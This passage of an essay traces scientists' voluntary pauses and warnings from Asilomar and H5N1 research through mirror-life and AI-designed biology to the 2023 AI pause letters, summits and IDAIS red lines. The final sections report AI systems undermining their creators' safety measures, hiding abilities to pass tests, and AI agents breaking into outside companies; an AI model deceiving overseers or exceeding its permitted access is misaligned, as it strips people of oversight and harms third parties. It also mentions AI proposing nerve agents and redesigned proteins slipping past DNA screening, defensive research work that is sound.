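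NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments did not need its advance approval. The biologists planned for the end of their rules better than the drafters of the treaties Finke reviewed, because from the start they treated the rules as estimates and asked for research that could prove them wrong.

### Criticisms of Asilomar

Some critics thought the biologists had been too cautious. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret signing it and considered the alarm groundless. Later evidence suggests that the halt prevented little or no harm, but nobody had that evidence in 1974, and a seven-month halt was a fairly small sacrifice for time to look for it.

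Others objected that scientists had judged their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. Most participants at Asilomar stood to gain if research resumed, and few were experts on how bacteria spread. The risk depended on whether bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, and Berg and colleagues conceded that molecular biologists do not usually study this.

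Defenders could reply that journalists had attended the meeting, and that the participants adopted stricter rules than the hazards turned out to justify. A better test came in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and appointed a panel of residents with no stake in the research to examine them. After months of hearings, the panel reached much the same conclusion as the scientists and let the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions.

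The organisers had also kept the agenda narrow. They left out the genetic engineering of human beings, and Berg later said a few days were barely enough for safety alone. A narrower question was certainly easier to turn into rules. But they also left out weapons, and the usual defence, that governments had already dealt with those by treaty, turned out to be weak.

### The Soviet weapons programme

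The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Scientists helped make it possible. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 after Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and others had argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones, and that developing them would show poorer enemies how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

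The convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, but it did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample can become a large stock within days.

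The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had persuaded Soviet leaders that gene splicing could produce better weapons. In 1973 and 1974 they created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet researchers went on to make strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. Adding drug resistance to bacteria was one of the two types of experiment that Berg's group had asked scientists worldwide to postpone.

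The letter cannot have started this programme, because Soviet leaders had ordered the expansion before it appeared. A broader agenda at Asilomar would probably not have stopped it either. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but neither they nor their hosts could check what Soviet military laboratories were doing. The claim that everyone observed the 1974 halt can only apply to laboratories whose work outsiders could see.

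In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but several Western scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible, so the accident did not settle whether the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1992 a team led by Meselson visited the city and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a defector had described the programme to British officials, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

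Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a system of inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose defence and commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheats. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in other arms control talks.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That September Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had similar results. The US government had funded both projects, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes.

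Fouchier attracted attention by calling the new strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The two teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board worried mainly about deliberate misuse and less about accidents in laboratories that copied the experiments.

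The government passed this advice to the journals as a request. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission. Officials planned to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, for instance to watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds.

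On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and on experiments with viruses already altered to do so. In CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, welcomed the pause but thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan within 60 days.

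The plan to withhold details soon collapsed. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The advisory board then examined revised papers and reversed its position in March, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Its members now thought the viruses less dangerous than they had seemed. But Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, which was that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to the people who needed them and no agency was willing to create one.

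The Dutch government had more power over publication than the American board did. It told Fouchier that sending the paper to *Science* required an export licence, which it granted in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The researchers kept up their pause for another seven months. They had wanted to give governments time to decide how to make the work safe, but governments did not agree. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) reported in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment adequate for Fouchier's experiments. Canada's public health agency required the highest level for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people. Even these two wealthy democracies lacked the consistency that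 biologists had hoped for at Asilomar.

In January 2013 forty researchers declared the pause over. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that they had concluded the conditions for resuming existed in some countries and were close in others. Kawaoka argued in Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* that two of the nine mutations in the ferret virus were already circulating in the wild, so "that risk already exists in nature". But the researchers told colleagues who depended on American funding, including those abroad, to wait until the US government had set its terms, which it did the next month.

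The dispute had more effect on US policy than the pause did. The advisory board had proposed a system for overseeing dual-use biology in 2007, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* found that the government had still not officially responded when the ferret experiments became news in late 2011. The government issued its first policy on such oversight in March 2012. This fits Kingdon's account of agenda-setting, in which a prominent event can lead officials to take up a proposal that already exists.

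### The American funding pause

The government imposed the next halt. In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and in July officials reported that forgotten vials of smallpox virus had turned up on the NIH campus. That month the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic germs until somebody had properly assessed the risks.

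In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Officials cited the laboratory accidents, which probably explain the timing. The work was to pause during a formal assessment of risks and benefits, which was close to what Lipsitch's group had requested.

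The pause stopped 21 projects, but NIH later made exceptions for ten. It ended in December 2017, after consultants completed the assessment and the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing individual proposals. Some of the scientists who had wanted the pause thought the new procedure was too secretive, because the department did not at first publish the reviewers' names or the reasons for their decisions.

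### American rules in 2026

After the Covid-19 pandemic, more people suspected that risky experiments could start outbreaks, and successive governments tightened the rules. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

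The policy that finally appeared, United States Government (2026), bans federal funding for research with any of seven outcomes if it could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. If a project might produce such an outcome but isn't certain to, an agency can fund it only after an independent body confirms that it falls outside the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, and so can their institutions.

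The policy mostly exempts purely computational work and so far does not ban privately funded experiments. But universities that receive federal money must report those experiments to the government every year.

The biologists of 1974 named two types of experiment that any specialist could recognise, whereas the new ban depends on predicting what an experiment might produce and how much damage that might do. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten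 oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The 2025 suspension was still in force in late November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency writes its own requirements, which were due by 17 November. Days after that date, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers, still showed the projects as paused. About half of the 40 projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable.

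NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the 1976 guidelines that grew out of Asilomar, as amended since, with a policy covering all biological hazards in the laboratory, including unmodified germs. The policy would apply to every project involving these hazards at an institution that receives NIH money, even if the project is funded by someone else.

### Who could enforce each pause

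| Pause | Who could enforce it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Nobody formally; suppliers of plasmids could refuse requests | Agreement on containment at Asilomar |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | Nobody, though governments controlled grants and permits | The researchers' own declaration |
| Flu, SARS and MERS viruses, 2014–17 | US government, for new federal funding | A procedure for reviewing each project |
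| Dangerous gain-of-function research, since 2025 | US government, for all federal funding | Still in force; due to end when the new review system is ready |

Both voluntary pauses held although no one could enforce them, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. In each case the specialists were a small group who knew one another, and the people with the most to lose had signed the appeal. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) described such suspensions as "almost unheard of" in biomedical research.

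What happened during each pause mattered at least as much as who could enforce it. The biologists of 1974 had scheduled a meeting authorized to propose terms for resuming. The flu researchers had set a deadline, but nobody had the power to agree international terms, so they waited ten months past the deadline and then made the decision themselves. The current American suspension will end when officials finish their paperwork, regardless of whether the experiments are dangerous.

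Funding gives a government more influence over research than scientists' signatures on a voluntary pause do, and in 2012 and 2013 it gave the US government influence over a laboratory in Rotterdam. But funding cannot restrain work that another state pays for, as the Soviet programme showed. The 2026 policy bans American grants for life-sciences research in "countries of concern". The ban keeps federal money out of laboratories that the US government distrusts, but it also prevents the government from using grants to set safety conditions there.

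## Recent cases: warnings about mirror life and AI-designed biology

In 1974, biologists postponed experiments that several laboratories were ready to do. Fifty years later, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) asked scientists never to make a bacterium composed entirely of mirror-image molecules. The ability to make one is probably at least a decade away.

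### How a mirror bacterium could escape control

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror cell would do the reverse. By itself it would work like an ordinary cell, but its molecules would fit poorly with those of other living things.

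Immune systems depend on that fit. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that human cells carry receptors for molecules typical of bacteria. Nearly all of those molecules are chiral, so the receptors would probably miss the mirror versions. Without that early detection, the slower defences might never start. Antibodies could in principle bind to a mirror bacterium, but to make many of them, the body usually has to cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies.

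Some defences would still work. Certain immune cells swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres, so they might swallow mirror bacteria too, but nobody knows how much protection this would give. Cooper and Sweere point to children born unable to display bacterial fragments to their immune cells, who suffer severe infections from early life. At least 40% of them die despite aggressive treatment, and a mirror bacterium would probably evade more defences than these children lack.

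Outside the body, the viruses that kill most bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium, and amoebae would struggle to digest it. Its main weakness would be a limited food supply, because most natural sugars have the wrong handedness. It could still grow, though slowly, on substances with no handedness, such as glycerol and some fatty acids.

All this evidence is indirect, since researchers have studied mirror molecules for decades but never a mirror cell. One weak point concerns glycans, the sugar chains that help immune systems tell their own cells from foreign ones. Their handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger response than isolated mirror proteins do. Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports work on the risks and on possible rules. Their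 article states the case for concern clearly, but because of these ties it is not an independent check on that case.

### A warning from people who had wanted to build one

Chemists had raised the problem in *Science* in 1992, but the warning had little effect on funders. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Public funders in China and Europe also supported related work.

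Some enthusiasts had thought of mirror life as a safety measure. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined a separate biology that would neither affect ordinary life nor catch its diseases. They had noticed that ordinary organisms could not easily attack a mirror cell, but treated this as a form of containment.

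Church wrote the 2024 warning with 37 others. The group included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity, from countries including Brazil, China, India, Japan, Britain and the United States. Most initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, and several had hoped to create them one day. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell but gave up in 2023 after learning about the dangers.

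The authors published a 299-page technical report with the warning, so that critics could examine each step of the argument. They asked for several things:

- Nobody should be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory, and funders should say that they will not pay for it.
- Governments and scientists should prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.
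- They should consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components, and passing further laws.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" called for no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make long-lasting drugs. It also said its conclusions would change if compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

The scientists who warned about mirror life did not accept containment as a sufficient safeguard, which is the biggest difference between their position and the rules that biologists adopted in 1975. A laboratory could guard against accidents by making a mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient. But once the bacterium existed, somebody else could remove that dependence fairly easily, or use the published method to build a version without it.

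It is hard to say why this warning had more effect than the one in 1992. The technology was much closer by 2024, and the analysis was far more detailed. The scientists' change of mind probably helped too, because a government has less reason to suspect a foreign scientist of trying to hold back rivals when that scientist has just abandoned the same goal.

### What has followed since 2024

Writing in Think Global Health, two opponents of creating mirror life describe a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, after which nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing an appeal against it. Further meetings took place in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. As far as the two know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped.

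Institutions responded more slowly. The science writer Tom Ireland reports in *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that several American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The British funder UKRI did no more than add mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not agreed to even a narrow moratorium on work that would lead directly to mirror life.

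In February 2026 the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for national and international rules against mirror life. This was a Track 2 statement, so it committed neither government. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing. A summary from United Nations University describes the risks of mirror molecules as low but those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

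The first rule of any real force was the ban on federal funding for mirror organisms in the American research policy of July 2026.

| Who acted | What they decided | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories at Asilomar, February 2025 | Nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks | Nobody |
| UNESCO's bioethics committee, 2025 | Recommended a global moratorium | Nobody |
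| Several American funders, 2025 | No money for creating mirror life | Researchers they fund |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board, March 2026 | Called for multilateral action before mirror life becomes feasible | Nobody |
| US government, July 2026 | No federal money for mirror organisms | Institutions that receive federal money |

The 2024 warning probably explains why the American policy includes mirror organisms. The policy as a whole grew out of a dispute over pathogen research and Covid-19, which did not involve mirror life. There had been no mirror-life accident, and the same government had funded mirror-life research five years before the warning. The ban also closely matches the warning's recommendation to funders.

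The support is somewhat less broad than it appears, because much of the follow-up involved one organisation. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on mirror biology, and it provides staff support to an international working group at the Carnegie Endowment, which is preparing policy recommendations. A separate review by Germany's central committee on biological safety is therefore more informative. The committee examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), though Relman also co-wrote the warning.

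The discussion among governments is still at an early stage. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the basic facts for officials who may be new to the idea.

### The argument for waiting

Critics object to limits on the research that might one day make a mirror bacterium possible, but hardly any of them defend building one now. The best-known is Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image versions of the machinery that copies and reads DNA.

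Zhu (2025) argues in *Nature* that a mirror organism is far too distant to justify restricting basic research. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 units. It has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, and is still years from success. A cell needs hundreds or thousands of components, and biologists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from parts taken from other cells.

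Zhu proposes using the assembly of an ordinary cell from natural parts as a checkpoint. Once somebody did this, governments would know that the danger was closer, but they would still have time to write rules because making every part in mirror form would be much harder. By then scientists would also know more about the risks, and might have enzymes that could detect and destroy mirror molecules.

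Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject this approach. They think there are few reliable warning signs, and that it may be too late to prevent harm once the first mirror organism exists. Laws and treaties also take years, so governments would have to start well before they were sure they needed them.

Zhu's checkpoint involves natural parts, so it would come before anyone could build a mirror bacterium and would give the world some notice. Adamala and colleagues expect that once biologists can build an ordinary bacterium from wholly synthetic parts, they could build a mirror one the same way as soon as they had the mirror parts. The notice would therefore be shorter if laboratories kept improving their mirror parts in the meantime. The checkpoint would be safer if governments drafted the rules in advance and agreed that they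 would take effect when somebody reached the checkpoint.

The two sides disagree most about the mirror ribosome. It could speed up the discovery of mirror-image drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if it were certain that nobody would then put it into a cell. Zhu has declared competing interests, and some other critics work for companies with a stake in mirror molecules. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes two of them, along with the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, who does not work for such a company and called the concerns "very theoretical".

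Some scientists still want to synthesise mirror life. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium of the Biophysical Society of Japan where speakers discussed the risks but also presented new drugs, mirror silk and estimates of economic gains as reasons to do so.

Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Fady wants researchers to expose immune cells to mirror molecules, which would show whether the cells really fail to react and would not help anyone create a mirror organism. A strong reaction would be a reason to withdraw the warning.

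### Drug-discovery software and nerve agents

Warnings about AI-designed biology concern tools that laboratories already use. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about software like their own. The company used AI to propose new medicines and normally set it to avoid toxic molecules. To prepare a talk for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers set it to look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

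The researchers did not make any of them. A prediction of toxicity may be wrong, and producing a nerve agent takes skill and restricted ingredients, so the experiment showed only that one step towards a weapon had become easier. Urbina and colleagues suggested that developers control access to such models, companies set up a way to report misuse to the authorities, and science students get better training in ethics.

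The warning attracted a lot of attention, but nobody could fix the problem. Many groups had similar software and could get toxicity data from public sources, so changing one company's program would have achieved little.

### Repairing DNA screening before publication

A team led by Microsoft found a danger that particular companies could address. Biologists who want a gene usually order it from a company that makes DNA. Many of these companies use software to check whether an order resembles a known toxin or part of a dangerous pathogen. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

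In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether biosecurity screening software could recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The software missed some. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

They then followed the computer security practice of telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the public. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on one researcher's website, the team worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to test the software and develop repairs. The article appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after the repairs were in use.

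The article leaves out the details most useful to an attacker. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds the data and code, which the researchers sorted into tiers by how much harm they could do. Scientists who want access have to say who they are and why they need it, and people who see the more sensitive tiers must agree to keep them confidential. In 2012 the American biosecurity board dropped its plan to withhold parts of the bird flu papers, partly because nobody would run a system like this.

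GlobalSpec reports that after the repair, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. Nobody knows how many of the missed proteins would work. The test covered only variants of dangerous proteins already on the list. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous.

This alert reached the level of implementation, and there is little doubt that it caused the repair, because the people who found the weakness helped fix it and then repeated the test. Conditions were unusually good because there were few companies to tell, they wanted their screening to work, and the repair did not require them to give up any business. None of this needed an agreement between governments.

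### Where the law requires screening

The repair helps only when somebody screens the order, and no federal rule in the United States requires every private supplier to do so. Harvard's Belfer Center calls this a major gap, because American frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but leave other orders to the suppliers' discretion. A buyer with private money can therefore look for a supplier that checks less carefully. The centre also wants suppliers to verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Otherwise, a buyer refused by one company can try another.

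Britain's screening guidance, issued in October 2024, was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with compulsory screening, but the proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. The legal weakness was harder to repair than the technical one because legislators would have to impose costs on suppliers that currently avoid them, and those suppliers could move to countries with looser rules.

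### Giving up what nobody has

Cuéllar and colleagues compare mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons and give two reasons why restraint should be easier this time. The United States had already used atomic bombs when talks on international control began, but nobody has created a mirror bacterium. Mirror bacteria also seem to offer few benefits, whereas the bomb gave its owners a strategic advantage.

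The second reason is probably more important. Nobody had an atomic bomb in 1939 either, but the plan to keep fission research secret failed because the French group kept publishing, partly in the hope of raising money for nuclear power. A technology that nobody has yet is easier to give up, mainly because no factories, jobs or military plans depend on it. That advantage disappears if governments expect the technology to be worth having.

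Anyone who believes the 2024 warning has almost nothing to gain from building a mirror bacterium first. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without one, and as a weapon it would probably kill its owner's people and crops along with the enemy's. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues point out that a government or scientist might not believe the warning, or might expect to control the organism. They therefore want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and to share risk assessments, particularly with China.

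It is also easy to promise not to build mirror life while nobody can build it. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria sooner than the ten years or more that most experts expect, and the price should fall as the underlying methods improve. The present restraint is therefore weak evidence of how states will behave when a mirror cell is within reach, but it gives them time to agree on rules before any laboratory or ministry has a project to defend.

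The mirror ribosome may be a better guide to how hard that will be. A laboratory has spent ten years trying to make one, and drug developers could use it. Scientists have not agreed to refrain from making one.

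## The AI record: scientists' letters, dialogues and assessment bodies

AI companies already had products, customers and investors when researchers first asked them to stop, whereas nobody has yet created a mirror bacterium. The request came in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The two statements of 2023

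The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

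No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. The letter lacked most of what had helped the biologists in 1974. Berg's group had postponed experiments its own members wanted to do, whereas few of the 2023 signatories controlled a large training run. The letter also did not schedule a meeting to decide how work should resume. Elon Musk signed it, then announced his own AI company in July, before the six-month pause would have ended.

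The second statement asked for much less. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without changing their plans, and they did so alongside hundreds of researchers. The center later explained in its newsletter that it had wanted to establish a consensus about the risk, while the pause letter had called for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

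Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that the government was looking very carefully at the risk. Eight days after the statement appeared, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament in September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech the week before the summit.

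The statement reached the people who set the agenda, but they were already interested. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) traces the new urgency to the release of ChatGPT. The G7 countries had agreed to hold joint talks on generative AI ten days before the statement. On 24 May Sunak had met the heads of the three companies, who signed the statement within a week, so it is hard to separate the effect of the public warning from that of private persuasion.

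Some kind of summit was therefore likely anyway. The warnings probably influenced its subject more than whether it took place. Sunak's summit concentrated on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which were the signatories' main concerns, and gave much less time to issues such as biased decisions or copyright.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, had objected to that emphasis within days of the pause letter. They replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected the people AI companies were already harming. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that such warnings distract readers very little from present harms. But officials may be easier to distract, because a two-day summit has room for only a few subjects. The 2023 agenda gives the critics some support.

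### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and held three more summits over the next two and a half years.

| Summit | Main result for AI safety | Governments that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; a scientific report | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
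| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on severe risks; voluntary commitments from 16 companies | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Non-binding pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |

By the Paris summit, catastrophic risk was no longer the main subject. JD Vance, the US vice-president, used the summit to criticise European regulation and cooperation with China, according to Computer Weekly. A British spokesperson said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, eWeek reports. The name also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Contributions in the game that Hurlstone and colleagues ran followed a similar pattern, jumping after a warning and then declining.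 But the election of a new American government explains much of the decline in the summits' attention to catastrophic risk.

Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio told a reporter that he did not expect it to produce treaties. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argued that "international coordination can be informal" and that such events support it.

In research planning, for example, Singapore brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries in 2025, who agreed on a list of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes a session in New Delhi at which Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, named an update of this list as a priority for the next 12 months. The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026),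 came out five months later and covers how to assess the risk of losing control of AI and how to build secure facilities for testing it. The Singaporean government kept its promise quickly, but a list of research priorities doesn't require any country to limit its AI development.

### Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

The day before the Bletchley Park summit, scientists from China and the West issued a joint statement after meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Their meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its conveners were Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio, is a Turing Award winner, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

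These are officially Track 2 talks, but some participants work in government or have close ties to it. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the 24 people who signed the second statement, in Beijing in March 2024, included a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, and British government officials. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences and hopes that "disinterested scientists" will act as a counterweight to the companies. But the signatories have included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and a researcher at Anthropic. These two have a stake in the outcome, although they are better placed than professors to carry out what they sign.

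The scientists' requests became more specific from one meeting to the next.

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the outset |

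IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses on its own. The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other four. Those four would be hard to enforce without the fifth, because a model could pass every test by hiding its abilities.

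Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave room for argument about where each line is. When OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July 2026, they came at least close to the line on cyberattacks, but nobody had the authority to decide whether they had crossed it.

The Venice meeting focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be nearing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts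 to approve the safety case before the developer continued training or released the model.

This arrangement partly solves the problem of threshold uncertainty, because countries could agree to start stricter rules well short of the danger. The proposal depends on tests of what a model can do, and these have since become less reliable.

In Venice the scientists also asked states to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. They wanted research on how countries could check each other's claims, for instance through records kept by software or features built into AI chips. This research would address the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, but the techniques did not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust.

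By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists were citing examples of a risk they had earlier only forecast. Their statement said that some existing AI systems had already shown both the ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They presented it to senior Chinese officials and company executives, as they had done with their statement from the Beijing meeting.

The ministers' statement from Seoul, issued ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, contains the clearest sign that the scientists' statement may have influenced an official text. Its list of severe risks includes AI that could replicate and adapt "without explicit human approval or permission", where the Beijing statement had said "without explicit human approval and assistance". Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and British officials had signed the Beijing statement, so the wording could easily have passed from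 one text to the other.

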